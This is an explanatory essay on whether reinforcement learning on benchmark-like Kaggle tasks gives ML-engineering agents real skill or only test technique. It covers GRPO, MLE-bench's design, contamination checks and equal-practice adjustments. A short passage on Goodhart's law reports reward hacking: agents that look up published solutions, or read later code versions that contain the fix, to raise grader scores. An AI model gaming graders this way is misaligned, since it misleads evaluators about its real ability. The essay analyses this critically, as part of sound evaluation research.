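# Training AI agents on benchmark-like machine learning tasks: skill or teaching to the test?

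## What training environments and benchmarks are, and how close the two can be

Machine learning (ML) engineering is the work of preparing data and building, training, debugging and improving ML models. AI developers increasingly give this work to agents, which are language models that act over many steps with tools such as a code interpreter. Researchers measure how well an agent does this work by running a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. MLE-bench, for example, consists of 75 competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the best predictions from a dataset. Developers improve agents at this work through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task several times, a program scores the attempts, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

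Training tasks often closely resemble benchmark tasks. If an agent's benchmark score rises after this training, the agent may have become a better engineer, gained practice at one kind of test, or both. The score alone is not enough to determine which.

### One round of reinforcement learning

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and environment start-ups for a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI. They describe a training environment as the actions a model can take plus the surroundings that determine what those actions do, such as files, installed programs or a simulated website. A task within it consists of an instruction and a grader, which is the program, test suite or judging model that scores an attempt. Some people use "environment" to mean a single software container with a single task in it.

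*Frontis-MA1* (2026), a paper from Frontis.AI and Tsinghua University on an agent for ML engineering, describes how this works for a Kaggle-style task, in which the agent is given a dataset and a fixed metric and must produce predictions. A preparation script splits a competition's labelled data into a training part and a test part. The agent gets a description of the problem, the training data with its labels, the test data without them, and a sample submission file. The test labels go into a private folder. The agent writes a program, an isolated computer runs it, and a metric script scores the predictions against the private labels. If the program crashes, runs out of time or produces no valid file, the result is an error report instead of a score.

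Raw scores from different competitions cannot be compared directly, because some measure accuracy, where higher is better, and others measure error, where lower is better. *Frontis-MA1* therefore flips the sign of error scores and rescales each score between a worst and a best bound for that task. The basic reward is ((score − worst) / (best − worst))^α, where the fraction is limited to the range 0 to 1 and α is a positive constant.

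Training then updates the model's weights. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares attempts at the same task with one another. *AceGRPO* (2026), which applies a variant of it to ML engineering, reports training for 400 steps, with eight tasks per step and eight attempts at each task. In plain GRPO, an attempt's "advantage" is (r − m) / s, where r is its reward, m is the group's average reward and s is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two attempts out of eight earn 1 and the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure one of about −0.6. The update makes the model more likely to produce the text of the successful attempts and less likely to produce the text of the failures.

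When all eight attempts get the same score, the model has no difference to learn from. *Learning on the Job* (2025) argues from the GRPO formula that the training signal is strongest on questions the model gets right half the time. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that the model solves at least 2 or 3 per cent of the time.

Plain GRPO credits an attempt as a whole, and the grader scores only the final file. A successful attempt may contain both a sound habit, such as checking predictions on held-out data, and a narrow one, such as always stopping once the metric looks good enough for a medal. Training makes both more likely. Whether this kind of training builds skill or test technique depends on which habits earn reward across all the tasks.

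### The same object in two uses

A benchmark run is the round described above without the weight update. *RLE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of robot-learning engineering, defines each task by an instruction, an environment to work in, a budget, a specification of what the agent must submit, a separate environment for evaluation, and a verifier. *Frontis-MA1* lists nearly the same parts for its training tasks, and it takes the definition from MLE-bench and MLE-Dojo, a collection of ML tasks that also supports training. Barber and Denain say that one environment can be used for reinforcement learning, benchmarking, and supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate recorded successes.

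*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) defines two environments as different if their descriptions, supplied images or permitted actions differ, even when the underlying task is the same. The paper puts three existing benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench 2.1 (a set of practical command-line tasks), behind one common interface.

So the developer keeps training and testing apart by deciding which role each environment plays. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, assigns such roles to a list of coding environments. It uses R2E-Gym-Lite for the main training and SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bug fixes in real software projects, for evaluation only, and calls that separation non-negotiable. This keeps the test items out of training, but the training still resembles the test, since the guide picks R2E-Gym-Lite for practice at executable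 code editing, which SWE-bench also tests. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in his *2025 LLM Year in Review* that he had lost trust in benchmarks because they are almost by construction environments with checkable answers, and teams at the AI laboratories inevitably build very similar environments for training.

Contamination is the presence of test items or their solutions in a model's training data. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which measures how often agents take improper shortcuts in ML tasks, lists several indirect routes identified in earlier research: searches for matching text miss paraphrased test items, datasets derived from a benchmark carry over its content, and repeated queries to the same hidden evaluator leak information about the answers even when nobody copies the test data. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) notes that after direct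 reuse or close paraphrase of test items, a gain in capability is hard to tell from memorisation.

The other practice uses knowledge of what a benchmark requires, but not its test data. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this training on the test task in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. In their examples, developers prepare language models for multiple-choice exams by adding question-and-answer templates to the training text, or by testing which mixture of training data gives the best benchmark scores. They regard the practice as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but show that it still distorts comparisons between models. The equivalent for an ML agent is training on hundreds of Kaggle competitions that are not in MLE-bench. This leaks no answers, but it gives the agent long practice on problems that someone has already defined clearly, where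 a single score determines success and work that doesn't improve the score earns no reward.

### Four degrees of closeness

*Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) trains Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on competitions from MLE-bench and scores it on those same competitions. The model had the best final result on 8 of 12 tasks, compared with much larger models that were prompted but not trained this way. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can get a strong solution to a known problem out of a weak model, but it is no evidence of how well the trained model would do on other competitions.

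*AceGRPO* trains and tests agents on different Kaggle competitions. It starts from the MLE-Dojo collection, removes the 68 tasks that overlap with MLE-bench and trains on the remaining 134. It then tests on MLE-Bench Lite, a subset of MLE-bench with 22 competitions. An agent cannot do well on these by recalling a training task, but it can still benefit from what Kaggle competitions have in common, such as tidy files, familiar metrics and methods that tend to win.

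**A synthetic task with the same files and metric format.** Of the 5,758 tasks in the *Frontis-MA1* collection, 3,362 come from Kaggle datasets that had no competition attached. An automated pipeline created a prediction target for each dataset and packaged it like a real competition, with a description, training data, test inputs, a sample submission, hidden answers and a metric script. The paper acknowledges that targets made this way vary more in quality. These tasks have the same format as real competitions but are further from MLE-bench in origin. Ranking them as less close to MLE-bench than real competitions is only a rule of thumb, because a synthetic image-classification task may well resemble a given image competition more than a real sales-forecasting competition does.

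**Open-ended work on a company's own model.** An engineer might ask an agent to find out why the company's new model handles long documents worse than the old one, and to fix it. Nobody supplies a metric or a file of hidden answers, and much of the job is deciding what to measure. The work has little in common with Kaggle-style tasks beyond some basic skills, such as inspecting data, running experiments and reading error logs. Because it is so hard to grade, researchers test on substitutes. *Frontis-MA1* uses ten tasks from NatureBench, where agents try to match or beat results from scientific papers. These tasks differ from Kaggle competitions in subject but keep the hidden evaluator and the numerical score, so they test only part of what separates open-ended work from Kaggle-style tasks.

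Training and test tasks can be too different for a useful experiment, as well as too similar. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of how agents improve with experience of business tasks, gives each group five training tasks and five held-out ones in a shared business setting. According to its lessons on design, improvement may be the reuse of a template if the training tasks demonstrate the test procedure outright. But when training and test have nothing in common, a lack of improvement does not show that the agent cannot learn, because there was nothing to carry over. *GDPevo* therefore specifies beforehand which knowledge should transfer and what changes at test time.

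### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it to control something. The popular wording, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target, came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces it through Keith Hoskin to Marilyn Strathern. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several mechanisms behind the effect.

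The simplest way a benchmark score can overstate skill is through selection, which requires neither misconduct nor training. Let G be an agent's skill and M its benchmark score, with M = G + noise. Choosing the agent with the highest M means selecting partly for skill and partly for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that chooses players by height alone. If skill and noise are independent and normally distributed, with equal variance across the candidates, then on average half of any lead over the mean is noise, so a model that scores 10 points above the mean is only about 5 points above it in skill. The same effect occurs when a developer tries many training mixtures and keeps the one with the best benchmark result.

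In that model, a higher score still predicts more skill, so the damage is limited. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that, among the top scorers, a higher score goes with less of what one wanted if the gap between measure and goal has a much heavier tail than the goal. This means that very large errors are more common than very large merits.

Training goes further than selection because it changes what the score depends on. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a teacher whose students take two correlated tests. After the teacher drills general test-taking skills, the results of one test probably predict those of the other less well. This can happen without leaving the students worse off. Practice on Kaggle-style tasks could likewise make MLE-bench scores a weaker predictor of performance on ordinary engineering.

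In reinforcement learning, reward hacking means that a model raises the grader's score without doing what the task was meant to require. Barber and Denain report that a coding agent may search for a published solution, or read later versions of a software project that already contain the fix. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) did not study this kind of active manipulation because its models were too weak for it. Barber and Denain's interviewees ranked robustness against reward hacking first among their quality criteria, even though models had become better behaved over the preceding year. Reward hacking also makes transfer harder to interpret, because if the graders in training and in the benchmark have the same weakness, a trick can carry over from one to the other and look like skill.

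### Improper conduct and mistaken inference

A high score raises two questions that people often conflate. The first is whether the developer did anything improper, such as training on test items or concealing it, which training records and comparisons of the data can answer. The second is whether readers can infer from the score that the agent is good at ML engineering in general, and answering it requires results on other tasks.

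Even if a developer behaves properly, removing every MLE-bench competition from its training data and publishing its method, its agent's score may overstate how well the agent would do on unfamiliar work. If a developer carelessly lets three test items into a training set of thousands, that is contamination, but the agent may still be about as capable as its score suggests. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues raise a fair objection to treating closeness between training tasks and benchmarks as a fault, asking why knowledge of the eventual task should not inform training. A firm that needs predictions from tables of customer data is well served by an agent with long practice at that task, though the firm would be wrong to assume that the same agent can also repair the firm's language model.

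The following figures are invented. Two models start with the same scores on three tests, and both then get further training. The fresh tasks were created after that training and match the benchmark in kind and difficulty.

| Gain in points | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 20 | 12 |
| Fresh tasks of the same kind | 4 | 10 |
| Unlike work | 1 | 7 |

A reader who wants to know only which model now does better on the benchmark's own tasks needs just the top row, where model A leads by 8 points.

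Comparing a model's gain on the benchmark with its gain on the fresh tasks shows how much the gain depends on the particular benchmark items. Model B's gain falls from 12 points to 10, and model A's falls from 20 to 4. Contamination would explain A's 16-point loss, but so would a developer trying hundreds of training settings and keeping the one that happened to suit the benchmark, with no test items in the training data. The gap is therefore a good reason to inspect A's training data, but it doesn't prove contamination. B's small gap doesn't rule out contamination either, since a few leaked items might hardly change the total score.

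The bottom row is the one that matters for general skill. The safest comparison there is between the two models, because a point on work unlike the benchmark may not represent the same improvement as a point on the benchmark. B gained 6 points more than A, so on this evidence a company that wants help with its own model should prefer B, despite its lower benchmark score. The company should first check how many tasks the scores are based on. On a test of 22 competitions, one additional medal in a single run adds 4.5 points, so A's gain on the fresh tasks could be luck, and B's 7-point gain on unlike work would need to be confirmed in repeated runs before anyone relied on it.

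## A study of exam benchmarks: training on the task without the test data

Exam benchmarks, in which a language model answers written questions, allow much cleaner measurements of the effect of practice than agent benchmarks do. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues posted their study of this effect in July 2024 and published it at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025. They used two benchmarks that were very influential at the time: MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on world knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of math word problems that take several steps to solve.

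### Newer and older models at equal compute

The published version covers 56 base models, which were pretrained on text but not later tuned to follow instructions or chat. They range from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The study divides them at November 2023 because around then developers' technical reports began to mention practices that could amount to training on the test task. For example, Qwen's developers included instruction data in pretraining. Dividing the models at September 2023 or January 2024 instead gave similar results.

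A newer model may score higher just because its developer spent more computing power on it. To allow for this, the study estimates each model's pretraining compute as six times its number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training text. By this formula Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. Llama 2 70B, which is far larger but had only 2 trillion tokens, took about 8.4 × 10²³. The study then fits this equation to the scores:

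A = α · max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r + ε

Here A is a model's accuracy, C is its pretraining compute, and r is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 0.25 on questions with four options. Models start to do better than guessing when log C reaches c_e. Below c_e the first term is zero, and above it α is the gain in accuracy per unit of log C. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, and ε is random noise. If two models have the same compute, the terms for compute and guessing cancel, so θ is the average lead of newer models over older ones at equal compute.

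Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimated θ at 0.073 on MMLU and 0.191 on GSM8K, or leads of about 7 and 19 percentage points. In the first version, with 53 models, they found leads of about 7 and 17 points.

### The same practice for every model

Developers rarely publish their pretraining data, so outsiders could not measure how much each model had already trained on the tasks. The study therefore gave every model the same large amount of task training and then tested it again. For MMLU, the training material was about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks. For GSM8K, it was about 600,000 examples from two public collections of mathematics problems. Each model went through the material three times.

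After this fine-tuning, the difference between newer and older models was about half a point on both benchmarks and was not statistically significant. Some older models that had scored at the level of guessing gained more than ten points, while most newer models gained little, as one would expect if they had already received similar training.

Scores still rose with pretraining compute after fine-tuning, and the equation fitted them even better than before, so the fine-tuning did not erase all differences between models. To check whether the fine-tuning settings happened to suit the older models, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated the MMLU experiment with the best of five learning rates for each newer model and the original rates for the older ones. The difference between newer and older models stayed at about half a point.

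The method assumes that once a model has practiced enough, more practice makes little difference. Otherwise the newer models would have kept whatever lead their earlier practice had given them. The older models caught up, which is some evidence that the assumption holds for these exams.

The adjustment changed the order of the models considerably. On MMLU, models moved by 4.8 places on average, and one moved by 16. The Qwen 1.5 family looked clearly better than Llama 2 and Pythia before the adjustment and no better after it. Newer models still have a practical advantage that a comparison at equal compute leaves out. Llama 3 8B roughly matches Llama 2 70B with a ninth of the parameters, which makes it much cheaper to run.

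### Recreating the gap

If practice explains the newer models' lead, giving older models practice should produce a similar lead. The first version tested this by randomly splitting the older models into halves and fine-tuning one half. The published version compares the older models with fine-tuned copies of themselves, leaving out the smallest. This design is better because pre-existing differences between the two groups affect the result less. The copies led by slightly more than the newer models had, which makes sense because every copy had practised and perhaps not every newer model had. Fine-tuning both groups on the same material then removed the lead.

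So practice is enough to produce a gap of the right size. Contamination could still have caused the original gap, and the study's other check helps test that possibility. It uses ARC Challenge, a set of school-level science questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Evaluators usually score these by the "cloze" method, in which the model's answer is whichever option it rates as the most probable continuation of the question. On MMLU, the model sees all the options labelled with letters and has to pick one. Newer models had no significant lead on ARC or HellaSwag with cloze scoring, but they led by 11 to 12 points when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions in the MMLU format.

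A model that had memorised the answers should have done well in both formats, so leaked questions are an unlikely explanation. In the reverse experiment, which used cloze scoring on MMLU, the newer models' lead fell to less than one point. Most of their advantage on MMLU therefore came from skill at multiple-choice questions rather than wider knowledge.

The table below shows the gaps in the published version, in percentage points. None of the gaps in the last column is statistically significant.

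| Models compared | Test | Gap before equal fine-tuning | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer and older | MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| Newer and older | GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Older, with and without practice | MMLU | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| Older, with and without practice | GSM8K | 22.3 | 0.6 |
| Newer and older | ARC as multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| Newer and older | HellaSwag as multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

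The adjustment worked less well when the practice material did not match the test. MMLU Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, while the practice questions mostly had four. On MMLU Pro, the adjustment only reduced the newer models' lead from 3.6 points to 2.4, which was still significant. When the researchers cut the MMLU Pro questions down to four options, the lead after adjustment was 1.6 points and no longer significant. So even for exams, a fairly small difference in format can leave part of the gap in place.

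### Where the error lies

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not want to ban training on the test task, and they doubt that anyone could detect or prevent it. They compare it to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had done it were better prepared than the others. The organisers did not prohibit it, and athletes came to regard it as an excellent way to train. In their view, the mistake is to treat a difference in scores between unequally prepared models as a difference in capability.

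*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) takes a stricter view and classes deliberately including benchmark datasets in training as manipulation of a leaderboard that combines many datasets. That practice is narrower than training on the test task. According to both works, though, a developer can move up a ranking through its choice of training data alone.

### Training before testing

The same group later turned the adjustment into a general way of ranking models. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) fine-tuned 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters separately for each of 24 benchmarks, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models. They then checked how similar the model rankings were across benchmarks.

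They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The average rose from 0.52 without fine-tuning to 0.76 with it. Leaving ties aside, two benchmarks agreed on average about 76 per cent of model pairs before fine-tuning and 88 per cent after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Among the mathematics benchmarks it rose from 0.55 to 0.84, so even benchmarks meant to test the same skill had disagreed a good deal when models were prepared differently.

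The choice of benchmarks probably makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Zhang and colleagues needed benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples, and they dropped six because of anomalies such as fine-tuning that failed to help more than a fifth of the models. Zhang (2026) explains in *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree* that an ordinary leaderboard shows which model works best straight away, while a ranking after equal training shows which adapts best to new data. A company that will use an agent without further training needs an ordinary leaderboard.

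Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, use reinforcement learning to give models the equal practice, with almost no training data. A model first practises on one question with a known answer to learn what the task requires. It then practises on the benchmark's questions without the answers. It produces 32 responses to each of these questions, and those with the most common final answer earn a reward.

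Wang and Heckel applied this to mathematics models that other groups had fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in several cases by reinforcement learning. In the published results, the fine-tuned models scored on average 27 points higher than the base model. After every model had gone through the same practice, the gap almost disappeared. Different test conditions may explain part of the change, since the 27-point gap comes from scores in the original papers and the later scores come from their own runs. A fine-tuned version of a small Llama model scored 50.0 on a mathematics benchmark in the original paper and only 46.3 after the extra practice, possibly because of such differences. But the base model rose from 0.6 to 40.5 on the same benchmark, far more than different test conditions could explain.

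DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on the outputs of a stronger model, kept its lead after equal practice. Comparing models after equal practice can therefore distinguish some training gains from others. For the models that lost their lead, reinforcement learning seems mainly to have taught them how to approach the test, at least on these mathematics problems.

### Equal practice for machine learning engineering agents

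To apply the remedy to ML engineering agents, an evaluator would have to train every agent on the same set of engineering tasks before running MLE-bench or a similar test. This requires access to the models' weights, which many companies do not give. Zhang and colleagues concede that some commercial providers make fine-tuning difficult, and blame the providers. That may be fair, but it does not help evaluators who have to compare two closed agents today. They could still apply the method to agents built on open-weight models.

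Data is less of an obstacle for Kaggle-style tasks than for paper replication and open-ended engineering work, which offer far fewer graded tasks. Evaluators could build a common training course from a collection such as the one in *Frontis-MA1*, after removing everything that overlaps with the test. In the limitations passage of the exam study's first version, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that scarce data matters little if developers lack it too. Private data is a harder problem, because evaluators cannot match training on data they can't access.

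Computing time is a serious problem. Fine-tuning all the models in the exam study took about 10,000 hours on H100 graphics processors, or roughly 180 hours per model. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, training one small model on one Kaggle competition took one to three days on eight A100 processors, which is 192 to 576 processor hours. Preparing a small agent for a single competition therefore took about as many processor hours as preparing an average model for both exams, though the comparison is rough because the chips differ. A shared course would avoid separate training for each competition, but a run as long as *AceGRPO*'s involves 25,600 attempts. At ten minutes of computing per attempt, that would take more than 4,000 machine hours for each agent in the comparison.

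Wang and Heckel's method is faster on exams than fine-tuning on a training set. In their GSM8K test, it took 6.6 times as long as an ordinary evaluation, compared with 32 times for fine-tuning. However, they warn that majority voting works poorly for code generation, because agreement among sampled programs is a poor guide to whether they are correct. They leave agents to future work.

Even with open weights, plenty of tasks and a large budget, an evaluator would not know when the agents had practised enough. Multiple-choice technique is a small skill that models can learn from some tens of thousands of questions. Kaggle technique includes choosing model types, validating them and managing time, and it may keep improving over much longer training. An agent with a long private training history could therefore stay ahead after the shared training, and its lead might still come from extra practice.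 Agents could also learn different amounts from the same training, since a weak agent learns nothing from tasks it always fails.

The nearest published work on agents seems to be *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026), which studies agents that search for information. It notes that benchmarks for such agents standardise the questions but supply no shared training environment, and it compares reinforcement learning methods under one common set-up. Completing the document collection that the agents search improved results more than switching training algorithms did. The paper does not adjust the scores of released agents, but its result suggests that a shared course for ML engineering would need to give everyone the same datasets, software and computing limits, because a flaw in the environment could affect results more than the differences under study.

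The reformatting check from the exam study is much easier to apply to agents, because it requires neither access to weights nor training. An evaluator could give two agents the same prediction problem in two forms: the usual Kaggle package, with a named metric and a sample submission file, and a folder of raw records with a plain request from a colleague. The evaluator would grade both against the same hidden answers. If one agent leads by a wide margin on the package but only slightly on the plain request, its lead depends partly on the Kaggle format. The plain request is also harder, though, since the agent must work out what to predict and in what form to deliver it. The evaluator should therefore change one feature at a time, such as removing only the sample file, to find out which part of the format the lead depends on.

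## MLE-bench: how far Kaggle competitions stand for machine learning engineering

MLE-bench tests agents by entering them in past Kaggle competitions. The competitions are public and share one format, so developers can easily collect or generate similar tasks to train an agent for ML engineering. The value of that training depends on how closely an engineer's work resembles a Kaggle competition.

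### How OpenAI built the benchmark

For *MLE-bench*, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) started with 5,673 finished Kaggle competitions. They excluded community competitions, which get less vetting, and reviewed the remaining 586 by hand. They kept 75 for the test and seven more as a development set, so that people can adjust an agent without using the test competitions.

The selection rules favoured well-defined problems. A competition qualified only if its description was complete, a local program could compute its metric, its training and test data came from the same distribution, and entrants submitted a table of predictions. It also had to be solvable without data from other websites.

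The team then estimated that an experienced engineer would need under 2 hours to reach a sensible solution in 22 competitions, 2 to 10 hours in 38, and more than 10 hours in 15, not counting model training time. The 22 easiest make up MLE-bench Lite, which takes far fewer resources to run because its datasets total 158 gigabytes, compared with 3.3 terabytes for the full set.

Kaggle often keeps the test labels secret even after a competition ends. In those cases Chan and colleagues made a new test set from the public training data, usually by holding out 10 per cent of it, and checked that the sample submission scored about the same on the old and new test sets. They also wrote a grading program for each competition and saved a copy of its private leaderboard, the final ranking on data whose scores entrants could not see during the contest.

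An agent earns a medal if its score would have earned one on that leaderboard. The thresholds depend on the number of teams. In a competition with 2,000 teams, the top 200 get at least bronze, the top 100 at least silver and the top 14 gold. With fewer than 100 teams, bronze goes to the top 40 per cent. The main measure is the medal rate, the share of attempts that earn at least bronze. It is demanding, since only nine people had won medals in 75 or more Kaggle competitions when Chan and colleagues checked in October 2024.

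### One competition from data folder to medal

In 2019 a group of chemists and mathematicians at British universities ran a competition called champs-scalar-coupling. Entrants had to predict the strength of the magnetic interaction between two atoms in a molecule. Quantum mechanical calculations can already give the answer, but they take days or weeks per molecule, and the organisers wanted a method fast enough for everyday chemistry.

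An agent that attempts this task in MLE-bench gets a folder containing a description, a table of atom pairs with their measured interactions, a second table of pairs without these measurements, and files listing every atom's position. A sample submission shows the required format, with a prediction of zero for every pair. No molecule appears in both tables, so an agent cannot do well by memorising individual molecules.

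The standard set-up gives the agent 24 hours on a machine with one graphics processor. The agent can use a tool to check that its file has the right format, but the tool gives no score, so the agent has to set aside some of its labelled data to estimate how well it is doing. AIDE, a scaffold designed for Kaggle competitions, organises this work as a tree. It prompts the language model to draft several programs, runs them, and then repeatedly prompts it to repair or improve a promising one. At the end, AIDE submits the attempt with the best estimated score, which is sometimes not the best attempt.

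The grader calculates the average absolute error for each type of interaction, takes the natural logarithm, and averages over the types:

score = (1/T) · Σ ln(MAE_t)

T is the number of interaction types and MAE_t is the average absolute error on type t. Lower scores are better. If the average error is 0.2 on every type, the score is ln 0.2, or about −1.61. Halving all the errors brings it to about −2.30. Because of the logarithm, halving the error on any one type lowers the score by 0.69/T, whether the agent already predicts that type well or badly.

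Finally, the grader compares the score with the saved leaderboard. In a competition with 2,000 teams, a score that would have placed 150th earns bronze, and one that would have placed 201st earns no medal.

This competition also has a fault, which OpenAI lists in the *MLE-bench* code repository. One of the files of atom positions lacks the test molecules, so an agent that loads only that file has no positions for the molecules it must make predictions about. OpenAI lists problems with 11 of the 75 competitions and has put off repairs until a second version so that existing scores stay comparable.

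### Scores from 2024 to 2026

When MLE-bench launched in October 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview running in AIDE had the best result, earning a medal in 16.9 per cent of attempts. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, reached 8.7 per cent in AIDE but only 4.4 and 0.8 per cent in two general-purpose scaffolds. Those two tended to end their runs early, sometimes within the first few minutes of the full day they had.

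By 2026 published scores had risen to between 60 and 80 per cent, though they were measured under different conditions. In an April 2026 copy of OpenAI's leaderboard, a system called Disarray is first, and MLEvolve is among the best of those that report no use of leaked answers. *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports results for an agent built at Google and Johns Hopkins University. *Praxist* (Li, Murtadha and colleagues, 2026) compares a system from Sapient Intelligence with Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent.

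| System and model | Medal rate (%) | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE, o1-preview | 16.9 | 24 hours, average of 16 runs |
| MLEvolve, Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 61.3 | 12 hours, average of several runs |
| Disarray, several models | 77.8 | 24 hours, average of several runs, uses leaked test labels |
| Pro² Agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro | 70.7 | 24 hours, one run |
| Pro² Agent, same models | 76.0 | 48 hours, one run |
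| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.3 | 24 hours for most tasks, one run |
| Praxist, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.0 | 24 hours for most tasks, highest-scoring accepted attempt on each |

Disarray's entry is marked because of leaks in the benchmark itself. OpenAI lists four competitions whose files reveal, or nearly reveal, the answers. In one, the task is to predict whether a request for a free pizza will succeed, and a data field names the giver. Each competition is worth 1.33 points, so these four can add at most 5.3 points to a score. OpenAI marks an entry only when its developers report that they used such leaks.

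Praxist's 80.0 per cent has a different problem, because for each competition Li and colleagues report the attempt with the highest official score among those that passed an integrity review. If they chose among many attempts this way, they used the test set to pick the best one, which a Kaggle entrant can't do with the private leaderboard. Picking the best of several attempts can raise the medal rate a lot. When Chan and colleagues counted a competition as a success if any of eight attempts earned a medal, o1-preview's rate rose from 16.9 to 34.1 per cent. Li and colleagues did review the attempts strictly, rejecting 90,423, and they decline to compare their figures with the public leaderboard.

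About 70 per cent within 24 hours is therefore a reasonable estimate of what the best agents achieved in 2026 without test-set feedback. Chen and colleagues list two other systems at that level, AIBuildAI-2 at 70.7 per cent and ScienceFlow at 70.2. Luck seems to play little part in ScienceFlow's result, because the agent wins medals in nearly the same competitions on every run. According to *ScienceFlow* (2026), it won a medal in 54 competitions (72.0 per cent) in at least one of three runs, barely more than its average for a single run.

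These rates describe a whole system rather than a language model. Chen and colleagues compared their agent on MLE-bench Lite with a simpler loop that used the same models to write and revise code directly. The full agent's first complete solution earned a medal in 57.6 per cent of attempts, compared with 12.1 per cent for the simple loop's. *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026) reports a rate of 40.9 per cent on Lite for an agent that started with no stored experience and 77.3 per cent for the same agent after it had accumulated reusable skills. A company whose problems are all new to the agent should expect a rate closer to the lower figure.

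Medals can also be a poor guide to which of two agents is better. In one Lite competition, on detecting cacti in aerial photographs, 150 teams got a perfect 1.0 on the metric, which measures how reliably a model ranks photographs with cacti above those without. *MLE-World* (2026) notes that a submission scoring 0.99996 beats almost 88 per cent of teams but wins no medal. On a set of 17 competitions, the basic AIDE agent won gold 11.8 per cent of the time, compared with 5.9 per cent for a variant called Fusion. But Fusion produced valid submissions far more often and ranked 10 percentile points higher on average. *MLE-World* bases its conclusions on average rank and reports medals only for comparison.

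### Two checks for contamination

All 75 competitions and many of the winning solutions are public. The rules of MLE-bench require agents to make their predictions with a model they train, and forbid them to look up other people's solutions. Chan and colleagues supply one tool that searches an agent's logs for violations and another that compares its code with the top 50 public notebooks for the competition. They found no violations and no plagiarism among the medal-winning submissions. Neither tool can detect a language model that reproduces the winning strategy from its training data in new code, so they ran two further checks on GPT-4o.

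Chan and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o's familiarity with a competition correlated with its score. Language models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they have trained on, so the researchers measured familiarity as the average probability that GPT-4o's base model gave to each token of the competition's main page and its five most popular discussion posts, which winners often write. They found no correlation between this measure and GPT-4o's score in the competition, scaled between the sample submission and the gold threshold.

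For the other check, they rewrote all 75 descriptions to hide where the tasks came from, removing every mention of Kaggle, the competition's name and any text the agent did not strictly need. GPT-4o won medals in 8.5 per cent of attempts with the original descriptions and 8.4 per cent with the rewritten ones.

These results are evidence against simple recall, in which the model recognises a competition by name and reproduces its solution. They are weaker evidence against anything subtler. The medal rates have standard errors of 0.6 and 1.0 percentage points, so the difference between them is uncertain by about 2.3 points either way. The rewriting could have reduced GPT-4o's medal rate by more than a quarter without the experiment clearly showing it.

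The rewritten descriptions also kept many recognisable details. In the one for champs-scalar-coupling, which Chan and colleagues print, the task is still to predict the "scalar_coupling_constant" between atom pairs, and the file names, column names and example row numbers are unchanged. A model trained on the winners' posts could easily identify the task from these details.

The familiarity check could miss a real benefit from familiarity if the most discussed competitions also tend to be harder, because the difficulty could cancel out that benefit and leave no correlation. Chan and colleagues found that models won medals on competitions from 2013 to 2022 but struggled on later ones. They point out that the later competitions are often more difficult, but less public discussion of them would produce the same pattern.

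GPT-4o's results are also weak evidence about the agents of 2026, and Chan and colleagues make no claims about future models. In early experiments, they found that GPT-4's base model could continue a well-known Kaggle dataset about the *Titanic* after seeing its first few rows. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025), a position paper written mostly by Kaggle staff, reports that every major language model they had tested had detailed knowledge of the contents of standard Kaggle test datasets. It recommends treating an evaluation as leaked once anyone shares its test data online. By that rule, much of MLE-bench had leaked before it came out. The paper recommends testing AI with new competitions that have fresh tasks.

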